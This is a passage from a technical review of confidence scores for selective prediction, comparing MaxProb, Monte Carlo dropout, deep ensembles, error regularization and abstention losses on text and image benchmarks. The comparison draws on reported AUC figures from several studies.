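| Strong | 0.92, 0.88, 0.95, 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.0015 |
| Unstable | 0.90, 0.40, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.0725 |
| Weak but steady | 0.14, 0.06, 0.11, 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.0009 |

Ranking by the mean puts the strong answer first and the weak one last, but ranking by the variance puts the weak answer first, even though the model gives it only a 10% chance.

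A short calculation explains when this happens. Write the probability of the top answer as $p = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$, where $g$ measures how far its logit leads all the others combined. If dropout shifts $g$ by a small random amount with standard deviation $s$, then

$$\text{Var}(p) \approx s^2\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The variance is largest at $p = 0.5$ and falls on both sides of it, so answers with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 both get a variance of $0.0081\,s^2$. This does no harm when a task has only two labels, because the top answer always has a probability of at least 0.5, and above that point the variance shrinks as the probability grows. In extractive question answering, the top answer is one of thousands of possible stretches of text and can easily have a probability below 0.5. In that range the variance grows with the probability, so treating low variance as confidence ranks less probable answers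 above more probable ones.

### Four studies side by side

| Study | Score | Runs | Test data | Result against MaxProb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kamath and colleagues | Mean | 30 | Mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions | Better: AUC 18.35 against 20.54 |
| Kamath and colleagues | Variance | 30 | The same | Much worse: 28.13 against 20.54 |
| Xin and colleagues | Variance | 10 | Nearly all familiar | Worse in 19 of 20 comparisons |
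| Varshney and colleagues | Combined runs, apparently the mean | 10 and 30 | Familiar, unfamiliar and adversarial, tested separately | Better on familiar data, mixed on unfamiliar data, mostly worse on adversarial data |
| Gu and Hopkins | Both | 30 | Familiar | Better in an estimated 62% to 85% of trials |

No study found the mean worse than MaxProb on familiar data. Most of the disagreement between studies is about the variance, which did well in one and badly in two.

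### On mixed questions, the mean matches a trained calibrator

Kamath and colleagues tested both scores on the same mixtures of SQuAD and unfamiliar questions they had used for their calibrator. They also built a version of the calibrator that uses softmax probabilities averaged over the 30 dropout runs, with the variance as an extra input.

| Confidence score | Risk–coverage AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
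|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.54 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Dropout variance | 28.13 | 24.5% | 15.4% |
| Calibrator without dropout | 18.47 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Dropout mean | 18.35 | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Dropout mean, model also trained on the known domain | 17.72 | 59.6% | 30.4% |
| Calibrator with dropout, trained on SQuAD only | 17.84 | 58.4% | 34.3% |
| Calibrator with dropout, trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 17.31 | 60.0% | 35.0% |

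The dropout mean did as well as the trained calibrator and used no labelled examples beyond the model's own training data, so a developer with spare computing power but no extra labels can get the calibrator's full gain. With 4,000 labelled questions, a developer can get the same gain from the calibrator with far less computation, because its random forest adds almost none to a single run of the model.

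The gains from dropout and the calibrator partly add up. Dropout alone lowered the AUC by 2.19 points, the calibrator alone by 2.07, and the two together by 3.23, about 30% of the gap between MaxProb and a perfect ordering. The combination helps most when the required accuracy is high. At 90% accuracy on a test of 8,000 questions, the calibrator with dropout answered about 2,800, compared with about 2,360 for the dropout mean and 1,690 for MaxProb.

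Kamath and colleagues do not explain why the mean helps so much on a mixture. A likely reason is that a model's probabilities shift more under dropout on unfamiliar questions than on familiar ones. In the invented example, the unstable answer might have a MaxProb of 0.75 in the normal run but average 0.55 over the dropout runs. If the average fell most on unfamiliar questions, it would lower the scores that MaxProb sets too high.

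The variance score did much worse than MaxProb, answering half as many questions at 80% accuracy, as the calculation above predicts for a task with thousands of candidate answers. Answers with probabilities near 1 still have the lowest variance and rank first, but answers with low but steady probabilities rank soon after them. This fits the small drop in coverage between the two accuracy targets, from 24.5% to 15.4%, although Kamath and colleagues did not examine which answers the variance score selected. Training the model on the known domain as well improved the variance score only to 26.67.

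### Variance with ten runs on familiar data

Xin and colleagues tested only the variance. They fine-tuned BERT-base, BERT-large and ALBERT-base, and trained an LSTM, a much smaller, older kind of network, from scratch. The tasks were MRPC, QNLI, MNLI and SST-5, which grades the sentiment of sentences on five levels. They ran each model ten times on every test example, switching off 1% of the units. MNLI has two test sets, so the four models and five test sets gave 20 comparisons between dropout and MaxProb. Dropout did better in only one, with BERT-large on one of the MNLI sets, where it scored 482.0 against 486.1 for MaxProb (lower is better).

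The losses were often large. Besides the AUC, Xin and colleagues report the share of all pairs of examples in which a wrong answer outranks a right one. Dividing that share by the product of the model's accuracy and error rate, then subtracting the result from 1, gives the AUROC. The table shows these AUROCs for the matched part of MNLI, whose texts come from the same genres as the training data.

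| Model | AUC, MaxProb | AUC, variance | AUROC, MaxProb | AUROC, variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1984.0 | 3554.1 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| BERT-base | 514.8 | 639.0 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| BERT-large | 486.1 | 482.0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| ALBERT-base | 469.3 | 921.1 | 0.82 | 0.61 |

For the LSTM, the dropout variance ranked answers no better than chance. Xin and colleagues concluded that confidence from dropout does not align well with how difficult an example is. Their experiment supports this for the variance, but they did not test the mean.

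They also varied the dropout settings for BERT-base. Switching off more than 1% of the units made the ranking worse, and switching off fewer did not improve it. Dropout needed at least 20 runs to match MaxProb, which they consider an extremely large amount of computation.

Variance is hard to estimate from a few runs. If the probabilities across runs follow a normal distribution, the typical relative error of a variance estimated from $K$ runs is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 47% for ten runs and 26% for thirty. Errors that large change the ranking of answers whose true variances are similar. The mean takes fewer runs to estimate. If the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.05 across runs, the mean of ten runs is typically off by only 0.016.

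The results of Varshney and colleagues allow a rough check, because they also tested BERT-base on MNLI and used ten runs in their less compute-intensive setting. Dividing Xin and colleagues' summed AUCs by the number of test examples, about 9,800, puts the two studies on the same scale. The MaxProb scores are then close, at about 5.3% for Xin and colleagues and 5.47% for Varshney and colleagues, but the dropout scores are about 6.5% and 5.07%. With the same model type, task and number of runs, the variance raised the AUC, while the combined runs that Varshney and colleagues used lowered it. A difference in dropout rate may also have contributed, but Varshney and colleagues don't report theirs.

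### Ten seeds and a fairer measure

Gu and Hopkins compared the mean, the variance and MaxProb on six classification tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. They fine-tuned BERT-base on half of each training set and used the other half to tune each method. They trained every model ten times with different random seeds, which gave 60 trials. Their measure, refinement, equals the AUROC when no scores tie.

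Results varied so much between seeds that Gu and Hopkins, instead of relying on averages, estimated the chance that a method beats MaxProb on a randomly chosen task and seed. For both dropout scores, the 95% confidence interval ran from 62% to 85%, which is consistent with about 44 wins in 60 trials. Each win counts the same whatever its size, so the estimate shows that dropout usually helps, but not by how much. It also describes only these six tasks, since the ten seeds on each task share the same test examples. The gain was similar with the specialized training losses they tested in place of the ordinary one.

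The variance did well for Gu and Hopkins and badly for Xin and colleagues, even though the two studies share three tasks. Chance can't explain this, because a score that beats MaxProb about three times in four would almost never do worse in 19 of 20 comparisons. The number of candidate answers can't explain it either. On MRPC and QNLI, two-label tasks that appear in both studies, the variance did worse than MaxProb with all four of Xin and colleagues' models. The number of candidate answers does help explain why the variance worked for Gu and Hopkins but failed in question answering. Five of Gu and Hopkins's six tasks have only two labels, and on those tasks the two dropout scores should give similar rankings.

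The most obvious difference between the two studies is the number of runs, 30 against 10, and Xin and colleagues' experiments show the variance improving as runs are added. But in Gu and Hopkins' tuning experiments, 30 runs did only slightly better than 10, and 50 did no better than 30, so the number of runs seems to explain only part of the conflict. Training may explain some of the rest. Gu and Hopkins passed over their data up to six times, compared with three for Xin and colleagues, and longer training tends to make a network overconfident, which would give dropout more overconfidence to correct. Neither study tests this explanation, and Gu and Hopkins do not discuss the contradiction.

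They also tested TrustScore, which uses distances instead of repeated runs. The method converts each training example to a vector, here BERT's final internal representation, and groups the vectors by their correct label. It removes the outliers in each group, meaning the vectors that are far from others with the same label. The confidence in a new answer is then

$$\text{TrustScore} = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest group with another label}}{\text{distance to the group with the predicted label}}$$

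If a new example is at distance 2 from the group for the predicted label and distance 6 from the nearest other group, its score is 3. A score below 1 means that the example is closer to another label's group than to the predicted label's. Gu and Hopkins removed 25% of each group as outliers. The method was too slow for whole training sets, so they sampled 800 training examples, and sampling 1,600 made little difference. TrustScore beat a random ordering, but it was the only method they thought their plots might already rule out. It also can't be applied directly to extractive question answering, because the possible answers differ between passages and form no fixed groups.

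### Unfamiliar and adversarial data

Of the four, only Varshney and colleagues test dropout on entirely unfamiliar or adversarial data. They describe their score as an ensemble of predictions from different dropout masks, which suggests they take the mean. The table shows the AUC for MaxProb and for 30 dropout runs.

| Training data | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 2.78 → 2.47 | 23.34 → 23.81 | 32.40 → 32.47 |
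| MNLI | 5.47 → 4.92 | 16.48 → 16.18 | 28.39 → 29.18 |
| DNLI | 7.36 → 6.69 | 53.59 → 53.67 | 51.85 → 53.24 |
| QQP | 2.00 → 1.80 | 31.72 → 23.61 | 60.90 → 62.52 |
| MRPC | 6.13 → 5.35 | 40.46 → 38.21 | 63.88 → 65.62 |
| SQuAD | 6.71 → 6.00 | 46.73 → 44.35 | 33.69 → 33.05 |

On familiar data, dropout lowered the AUC in every row, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, which agrees with Gu and Hopkins. The average gain on natural language inference was 0.28 points with ten runs, the figure given in the paper's text, and 0.51 points with 30 runs.

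On unfamiliar data, dropout helped with duplicate detection and question answering but not with inference. The paper's text gives an average improvement of 0.08 points on unfamiliar data, but the three inference rows average to a loss of that size. The model trained on QQP improved by 8.11 points, the largest gain any method achieved in the study. That result comes from one test set, MRPC, and one trained model, so we can't tell how well it would repeat.

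The question answering result is more useful here. Average AUC over the five unfamiliar datasets fell by 2.38 points, a gain about three times the forest classifier's on the same questions. Each dataset was tested separately, so the gain can't come from ranking familiar questions above unfamiliar ones. Dropout therefore sorted right answers from wrong ones better within a single unfamiliar domain, where calibrators given the seven simple inputs gained almost nothing. The improvement is still small in absolute terms, and the average risk over all coverage levels stayed above 44%.

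Most of these gains came from the first ten runs, which brought the AUC on unfamiliar questions down to 44.56. Adding 20 more lowered it by only another 0.21. An operator using dropout for question answering can therefore get nine tenths of the benefit with a third of the compute.

On adversarial data, dropout did worse than MaxProb for all five models trained on inference or duplicate detection, and better only in question answering. Varshney and colleagues attribute the losses to the poor accuracy of the individual runs. Every run uses the same trained weights, and switching off a few units does not remove a shortcut that the whole network has learned. If the model treats sentence pairs with the same words as duplicates, most of the runs will give the same wrong answer, and averaging them will not correct it.

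### Deep ensembles and what they cost

A deep ensemble trains the same network $M$ times, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. The system runs all $M$ networks on a question, averages their probabilities, picks the answer with the highest average and uses that average as its confidence. Unlike dropout, an ensemble can change the answer, and it is often more accurate than one network, so part of any gain in AUC may come from better answers.

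| Method | Training runs | Runs per question | Further needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 1 | 1 | Output probabilities |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | $K$, plus one for the answer | Ability to switch units off inside the network |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ | $M$ | Storage for $M$ networks |

An ensemble of five networks takes less computation to answer a question than 30 dropout runs, but five times as much to train as a single network. Dropout also needs access to the network's internals, and an ensemble needs several separately trained models, so a company that buys access through an API can usually use neither.

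Forms of dropout that need much less computation may lose the benefit. *Revisiting Softmax for Uncertainty Approximation in Text Classification* (2022) tested a version that switches off units in only part of the network. One softmax pass did as well or better, although according to the paper, full dropout may still be better when computation is not a concern.

There is little evidence on deep ensembles for text, and none of the four studies trained one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification* (2021) cites an earlier experiment with LSTMs in which ensembles of five networks did better than dropout and temperature scaling when the test data differed from the training data. The paper leaves ensembles out of its own experiments, partly because fine-tuning several pre-trained language models takes a lot of computation. Fine-tuned models in an ensemble also vary less than LSTMs do, since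 they all start from the same pre-trained weights.

### Average confidence against disagreement

Ensembles pose the same choice of score as dropout. An average measures how probable the networks think the answer is, and a disagreement score measures how much they differ. The two are related by a decomposition of entropy. Write $p_m$ for the probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar{p}$ for their average:

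$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, and the last term, also called mutual information, is their disagreement.

Suppose two networks both assign a probability of 0.5 to each of two labels. The total uncertainty is 0.69, the maximum for two labels, and the disagreement is zero. If one network instead gives the first label 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, the average is still 0.5 and the total is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it is disagreement. The system should abstain in both cases because the averaged prediction favors neither label. If it used a threshold on disagreement alone, it would answer the first question with full confidence.

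*Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) ranked the same predictions on held-out ultrasound images by three scores. The maximum softmax probability did best, with an AUC of 3.1%, compared with 3.6% for the variance and 4.5% for the mutual information. In question answering, the dropout mean also beat the dropout variance, but by a much larger margin.

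### Recent comparisons on images

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) introduced *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, and used it to compare more than 20 methods on image classification. Their ensembles had ten networks, and their dropout used 100 runs with half of the units switched off. They ranked answers by total uncertainty and measured accuracy as the system rejected more images. The risk–coverage AUC is 1 minus the area under this accuracy curve. The table shows ImageNet results, averaged over three repetitions, with the AUC in per cent. The last two columns give the AUROC for detecting images from outside the training classes.

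| Method | Risk–coverage AUC | Detecting similar classes | Detecting very different images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 7.3 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Dropout | 7.9 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Deep ensemble | 6.5 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Ensemble of output layers only | 9.8 | 0.681 | 0.733 |
| BatchEnsemble | 8.8 | 0.751 | 0.761 |
| Credal wrapper | 7.0 | 0.800 | 0.828 |

The deep ensemble had the lowest (best) AUC of all the methods, but it improved on a single network by less than one point. Training the ensemble on ImageNet took about 25 hours, compared with about 3 for the single network. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble lowered the single network's AUC from 0.7 to 0.3, while dropout raised it to 1.0. Hofman and colleagues call the single network "highly competitive" at selective prediction.

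Dropout's losses here are weak evidence about how it performs in language models, because switching off half of the units changes a network far more than the 1% dropout rate that Xin and colleagues preferred for BERT. Switching off so many units may also have made the network less accurate.

Two methods reduce the training an ensemble needs. One trains ten output layers on top of a shared network, and the other, BatchEnsemble, rescales one shared set of weights for each member. On CIFAR-10 both did about as well as a single network, so neither gave the benefit of training ten full networks.

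The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble. It takes the lowest and highest probability the networks give each label, and derives the answer and its uncertainty from those ranges. This made it better than the ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images but worse at selective prediction, the same trade-off that Xia and Bouganis found with outlier scores. A developer who chose a score by its out-of-domain detection results would have picked the worse one for deciding when to answer.

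*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tests more directly whether a score leaves errors undetected. It trains a small network to predict the main model's errors and measures how much this improves on using the model's own confidence alone. On CIFAR-10, the small network added almost nothing to any method. On a dataset of car models, it improved MaxProb a good deal, with or without temperature scaling, but added little to an ensemble of five networks, apparently because the ensemble's confidence already captured most of what a learned error predictor could find.

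Both comparisons measure selective prediction only on familiar images. Hofman and colleagues test unfamiliar images only as a detection problem, where every unfamiliar image should be rejected. The ensemble's gain there came mostly from very different images, and it was only 0.006 for similar classes. For mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar questions, the closest measured substitute for an ensemble is the dropout mean of Kamath and colleagues. It averages copies of one network with different units dropped, which probably vary less than ten separately trained networks.

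## Does changing the training loss make confidence more reliable?

A changed training loss adds computation only during training, whereas dropout and ensembles add it for every question the system receives. On data like the training set, such losses usually lower the risk–coverage AUC. Much of the gain on images comes from the networks making fewer mistakes rather than from more reliable confidence. The studies that proposed these losses did not test them on any text dataset other than the one used for training.

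### A penalty for pairs in the wrong order

Cross-entropy judges one example at a time, whereas selective prediction depends on how examples rank against each other. Error regularization, which Xin and colleagues proposed, adds a term that compares examples in pairs:

$$L = \sum_i H(f(x_i), y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i,j:\; e_i > e_j} \max\{0,\; c_i - c_j\}^2$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss. In the second, $c_i$ is the MaxProb of example $i$, $e_i$ is the model's error on it, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. When the model has a larger error on $i$ than on $j$ but is more confident on $i$, the loss adds the square of the difference in confidence.

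Suppose a batch contains one wrong answer with a MaxProb of 0.9 and three right answers with 0.95, 0.7 and 0.6. The first right answer has a higher MaxProb than the wrong one, so it adds nothing to the penalty. The other two fall short by 0.2 and 0.3, so the penalty is 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.13. Training then lowers the confidence of the wrong answer and raises that of the two right answers. Because the gaps are squared, one large gap adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same sum, so training corrects the most confident mistakes most.

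Xin and colleagues measure the error in two ways. The current-iteration variant sets $e_i$ to 1 if the model currently gets the example wrong and 0 otherwise. The history variant averages these values from the start of training, so an example that the model learned late keeps a high error even after the model gets it right. This average measures difficulty, like the measure Varshney and colleagues used for their calibrator.

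Comparing every pair in a training set would take far too long, so the penalty covers only pairs within the current batch. The history variant sorts the batch by past error and compares the worst 20% of examples with the other 80%. It also needs up-to-date errors for the whole training set, so Xin and colleagues record them ten times per pass through the data, which adds 30 rounds of predictions over three passes. The current-iteration variant adds almost no computation.

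### Gains on familiar data

The table gives the AUCs that Xin and colleagues report with no penalty, with the current-iteration penalty and with the history penalty, in that order. Lower is better, and values are comparable only within a column.

| Model | MRPC | QNLI | MNLI, matched | MNLI, mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 101.5 / 94.0 / 92.3 | 1539.1 / 1376.2 / 1368.0 | 1984.0 / 1976.0 / 1974.4 | 1990.0 / 1990.5 / 1987.4 |
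| BERT-base | 33.8 / 31.2 / 30.3 | 111.9 / 100.1 / 113.9 | 514.8 / 479.1 / 490.7 | 491.7 / 461.8 / 472.5 |
| BERT-large | 27.0 / 20.6 / 24.4 | 105.6 / 98.2 / 99.4 | 486.1 / 417.7 / 404.9 | 470.0 / 434.4 / 400.6 |
| ALBERT-base | 16.0 / 13.2 / 16.2 | 122.8 / 104.3 / 117.5 | 469.3 / 451.2 / 461.1 | 453.5 / 463.9 / 429.8 |

Each variant beat plain training in 14 of 16 comparisons. The history variant did worse with BERT-base on QNLI and with ALBERT on MRPC, and the current-iteration variant did worse with the LSTM and ALBERT on the mismatched part of MNLI.

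Xin and colleagues report an average improvement of about 10%, calculated by picking the better of the two variants in each table cell after seeing the test results. A developer has to pick one variant in advance. In the same table, the average improvement is 8.5% for the current-iteration variant and 5.9% for the history variant.

The ranking changed less than the AUC. For BERT-base with the current-iteration penalty, the reported shares of misordered pairs imply that the AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.82 on the matched part of MNLI and from 0.849 to 0.855 on QNLI. With ALBERT on QNLI, the AUC fell by 15% although accuracy stayed at 90.9% and the share of misordered pairs went up slightly. The penalty there probably moved a few very confident mistakes down the ranking, which lowers the AUC substantially but has little effect on the AUROC.

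That sensitivity makes the MRPC column hard to trust. Its test set has about 400 examples, and on the summed scale that these AUCs appear to use, moving one wrong answer from 10th place to about 130th lowers the AUC by 2.6. That equals the whole gain for BERT-base with the current-iteration penalty. Xin and colleagues report no spread over repeated runs, so a different random seed might have produced a change of the same size. The QNLI and MNLI results are more reliable because they are based on thousands of examples.

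### Examples with no right answer

Xin and colleagues also tested the penalty on inputs whose correct label the model cannot predict. They removed all neutral examples from the MNLI and SST-5 training sets but kept them in the test sets, where they make up about a third of MNLI and a fifth of SST-5. A model trained this way can predict only two labels, so it gets every neutral example wrong, and a good confidence score should rank those examples lowest.

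The penalty lowered the AUC in 16 of 18 comparisons. The largest improvement was with BERT-large on the mismatched part of MNLI, where the history variant lowered the AUC from 1852.3 to 1460.6. Both exceptions were with ALBERT, one for each variant.

On a second measure, thresholding plain MaxProb gave most of the improvement, and changing the loss added little. Xin and colleagues treated every answer below a confidence threshold as "neutral" and searched for the threshold that gave the highest accuracy. For BERT-base on matched MNLI, this raised the ordinary model's accuracy by 6.7 points, from 63.9% to 70.6%. Training with the current-iteration penalty raised the best accuracy by another half point, to 71.1%. The search used the test labels, as Xin and colleagues acknowledge, so a deployed system would do somewhat worse.

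These experiments do not test transfer to a new dataset. The neutral examples come from the same collections as the training data, and the model can never be right on them, as in Xia and Bouganis's image tests. The mismatched part of MNLI comes closer because its texts come from genres absent from the training data, but BERT-base was almost as accurate there (84.6%) as on familiar genres (84.9%). This shift is mild compared with the one Kamath and colleagues tested, where accuracy fell steeply on unfamiliar questions.

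### Ten seeds and the size of the batch

Gu and Hopkins retested error regularization in their ten-seed comparison on six GLUE tasks. They first tuned the weight $\lambda$ and found that runs with the same setting differed greatly, which supports the doubt about the MRPC results. They chose 0.05, which gave the most consistent results, and trained with batch sizes of 8 and 16.

Error regularization did not reliably beat plain MaxProb at a batch size of 8 or 16. It did better at 16 than at 8, and from this trend Gu and Hopkins estimate that it needs batches of at least 32. They could not test this because their graphics card lacked the memory, so the estimate is an extrapolation from two points.

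Batch size should matter because the current-iteration variant needs at least one wrong and one right answer in the same batch. Late in training, a model may get only 5% of its training examples wrong. With independent draws, 66% of batches of 8 would then contain no wrong answer, and the penalty would be zero. The share falls to 44% for batches of 16 and 19% for batches of 32. The penalty is also small when it does apply. In the batch of four above, a weight of 0.05 reduces it from 0.13 to 0.0065, whereas the cross-entropy on the wrong answer alone is at least 2.3.

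The two studies are compatible if the benefit is small and depends on training settings. A developer who tries error regularization should therefore use the largest batch that fits in memory and compare several seeds with and without the regularization.

### An extra output for abstaining

A second kind of loss gives the network an additional output that means "abstain". Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, built such a network, the deep abstaining classifier, to cope with wrong labels in training data. Write $a$ for the probability the network gives to abstaining and $q$ for the probability it gives to the correct label once the abstention share is removed. The loss for one example is

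$$L = (1-a)(-\log q) + \alpha \log\frac{1}{1-a}$$

Abstaining shrinks the first term, the cross-entropy, but the second term penalizes it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. For a given $q$, the loss is lowest at $a = 0$ if $-\log q$ is at most $\alpha$, and otherwise at $a = 1 - \alpha/(-\log q)$. With $\alpha = 1$, abstaining doesn't reduce the loss if the network gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.37. If that probability is only 0.1, the loss is lowest when the network puts 57% of its probability on abstaining, which cuts the loss from 2.30 to 1.83.

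Thulasidasan and colleagues prove that if the penalty $\alpha$ for abstaining stays constant, the network eventually abstains on everything or on nothing. They therefore train without abstention for some epochs, then start $\alpha$ low, so that the network abstains on all but the easiest examples, and raise it steadily.

In one experiment, 10% of the training images were smudged and given random labels. The network learned to abstain on smudged test images and on almost nothing else, but its risk–coverage curve "closely tracks" that of an ordinary network with a softmax threshold. The clear gain came from deleting the training images on which the network abstained and training an ordinary network on the rest. In a harder version, the labels of every monkey picture were randomized. The ordinary network was confidently wrong on many monkeys, and the abstaining network had a small but consistent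 advantage there.

On text, Gu and Hopkins found little benefit from this loss. They used the default settings, to which the results were not very sensitive, and reported that only dropout significantly improved on MaxProb. They also tried using the total probability of all labels except abstain ($1-a$) as the confidence score, but it did poorly, so they used the MaxProb of those labels instead. One likely reason for the weak results is that the GLUE tasks contain no block of systematically mislabelled examples like the smudged images, so the abstain output has little to learn.

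### SelectiveNet

In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trained the network for a chosen coverage, the fraction of inputs it answers. They compare this to an exam with ten questions, each on a different course topic, where students must answer five. A student who studies only the five easiest topics should do better than one who studies all ten.

SelectiveNet has a shared body and three outputs. The prediction head gives the answer, and the selection head gives a number $g$ between 0 and 1 that decides whether to show it. The auxiliary head learns the same task as the prediction head but always on all the data, and the system discards it after training. The selective part of the loss is

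$$L_{\text{sel}} = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, g_i}{\sum_i g_i} + \lambda \max\{0,\; c - \bar{g}\}^2$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction loss on example $i$, $\bar{g}$ is the average of the selection values, and $c$ is the target coverage. The first term is the average loss on the examples the network selects. Without the second term, the network could select only a few easy examples. With $\lambda = 32$, the value used in the experiments, the penalty is 0.32 if the target coverage is 80% and the network selects only 70%. The auxiliary loss has the same weight as the selective loss and prevents the network from settling on a subset before it has learned basic features.

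On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet's error at 80% coverage was 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for MaxProb on a separately trained ordinary network. At 95% coverage, the figures were 4.16% and 4.55%. On photographs of cats and dogs, SelectiveNet cut the error at 80% coverage from 0.68% to 0.35%. Geifman and El-Yaniv tested three image datasets and one regression task but no text.

One of their own results casts doubt on the analogy with the students. They trained a network for each of several coverages, then adjusted its threshold to reach the other coverages. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error of 0.79% and the network trained for 80% had 0.86%, a difference within the noise. The training coverage mattered only when it was further from the coverage being tested. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%.

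### Where the gains come from

All these comparisons are between a newly trained network with its own abstention score and a different network with MaxProb, so a gain could come from a better score, a better classifier, or both. The 2019 results cannot separate these causes because Geifman and El-Yaniv report the same full-coverage error, 6.79%, for SelectiveNet and the baselines, which indicates that the figure comes from a single ordinary network.

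*Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022) separated the effect of SelectiveNet's training from that of its selection score by keeping the trained network and replacing only the score. In its image experiments at 80% coverage, SelectiveNet's selection head had an error of 6.00%, compared with 4.47% for MaxProb on the same network and 4.99% for MaxProb on an ordinary network. SelectiveNet's training thus helped, but its selection head was worse than the MaxProb score it was supposed to replace. The paper attributes these methods' results to a classifier that generalizes better, not to the way they select.

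Similar arithmetic applies to two other losses that add an abstain output. *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss* (2026), which proposes another loss in this family, describes Deep Gamblers as adding one class to the real ones and using its probability as the signal to abstain. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) also adds such a class and feeds the model's own predictions back into training. The table converts the published error rates into counts per 10,000 test images.

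| Test and coverage | System | All mistakes | Mistakes shown | Mistakes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Ordinary network, MaxProb | 679 | 260 | 419 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Deep Gamblers | 612 | 197 | 415 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | Self-adaptive training | 605 | 174 | 431 |
| *Towards Better Selective Classification*, 80% | Ordinary network, MaxProb | 1,432 | 399 | 1,033 |
| *Towards Better Selective Classification*, 80% | SelectiveNet, selection head | 1,377 | 480 | 897 |
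| *Towards Better Selective Classification*, 80% | SelectiveNet, MaxProb | 1,377 | 358 | 1,019 |

Self-adaptive training gave 86 fewer wrong answers than the ordinary network after abstaining, but 74 of those came from making fewer mistakes before abstaining, and it withheld only 12 more. Deep Gamblers withheld slightly fewer mistakes than the ordinary network. These counts are approximate, because a network trained for one coverage may not have exactly the published accuracy at full coverage, but they agree with the 2022 paper. The headline result for self-adaptive training on CIFAR-10, an error of 1.93% against 2.89%, makes its confidence score look much better than the counts do.

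*Towards Better Selective Classification* also reports an exception on CIFAR-10 at low coverage, where the score that Deep Gamblers learns did better than MaxProb. But later evidence on images does not favour the losses. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* compared MaxProb, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and an ensemble, and only the ensemble consistently kept a reliable ranking.

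The explanation fits text less well. Gu and Hopkins checked whether error regularization and the abstaining loss changed the quality of the answers as well as the ranking, and found no sign that quality changed. Xin and colleagues also report only minor fluctuations in accuracy. Fine-tuning starts from a language model that already generalizes well, so a new loss may have less room to improve it than to improve an image network trained from scratch.

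### Text from other domains

None of these studies tests error regularization, the deep abstaining classifier, SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers or self-adaptive training on text from a different dataset than the training data. Gu and Hopkins treat domain shift as beyond their scope, and Xin and colleagues note that they did not cover question answering. Label smoothing is the only changed loss tested this way. Varshney and colleagues found that it helped on unfamiliar data with some training sets and hurt with one. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* covers shifts only for scores that need no retraining. It reports that several softmax-based scores, including those favoured in the 2022 paper, are sensitive to the scale of the logits.

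The gains may not carry over to out-of-domain questions. A model with an abstain output learns to recognize features that were confusing in training, such as a smudge, and an unfamiliar question may have none of them. MaxProb does worse on a mixed test set when it ranks unfamiliar questions too high relative to familiar ones. Error regularization compares only pairs of training examples, so nothing in its loss corrects that ranking.

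All of these methods also need a threshold, and Geifman and El-Yaniv found that thresholds chosen on the training images missed their target coverage. With a target of 75%, MaxProb covered 64% of test images and SelectiveNet covered 80%. They corrected this with separate unlabelled images. By their formula, 2,000 unlabelled examples are enough to set the coverage to within 3 points with 95% probability, provided that they come from the same distribution as the test data. An operator could therefore set the coverage even out of domain by collecting 2,000 unlabelled questions from real users, but would need labels to know the risk at that coverage.

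Error regularization could address the mixed-domain problem more directly if the training batches included known out-of-domain questions as well as familiar ones. The penalty would then apply whenever the model was more confident in a wrong answer to an unfamiliar question than in a right answer to a familiar one. Kamath and colleagues added out-of-domain questions to the training data but used the ordinary loss, and Xin and colleagues did not try the combination either.

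## How much of the measured difference comes from the metric, the grading or chance?

Networks trained with a new loss often had a lower risk–coverage AUC simply because they made fewer mistakes. A gap between two methods can also arise because the AUC weights some mistakes far more than others, because an automatic grader marked right answers wrong, or because the researchers trained the model only once. Many of the gaps between MaxProb and other methods are small enough that any of these could matter.

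### Two scores near 0.86

Gu and Hopkins illustrate the problem with two invented models that each answer ten questions. They score each model by the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better). Precision is the share of shown answers that are right, and recall is the share of all right answers that the system shows. The table adds the risk–coverage AUC, calculated from the same orderings.

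| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Order, from most to least confident | 4 right, 3 wrong, right, wrong, right | 2 right, wrong, 7 right |
| Precision–recall area | 0.863 | 0.865 |
| Precision–recall area of a random order | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Risk–coverage AUC | 0.218 | 0.143 |
| Risk–coverage AUC of a random order | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Misordered pairs | 7 of 24 | 7 of 9 |

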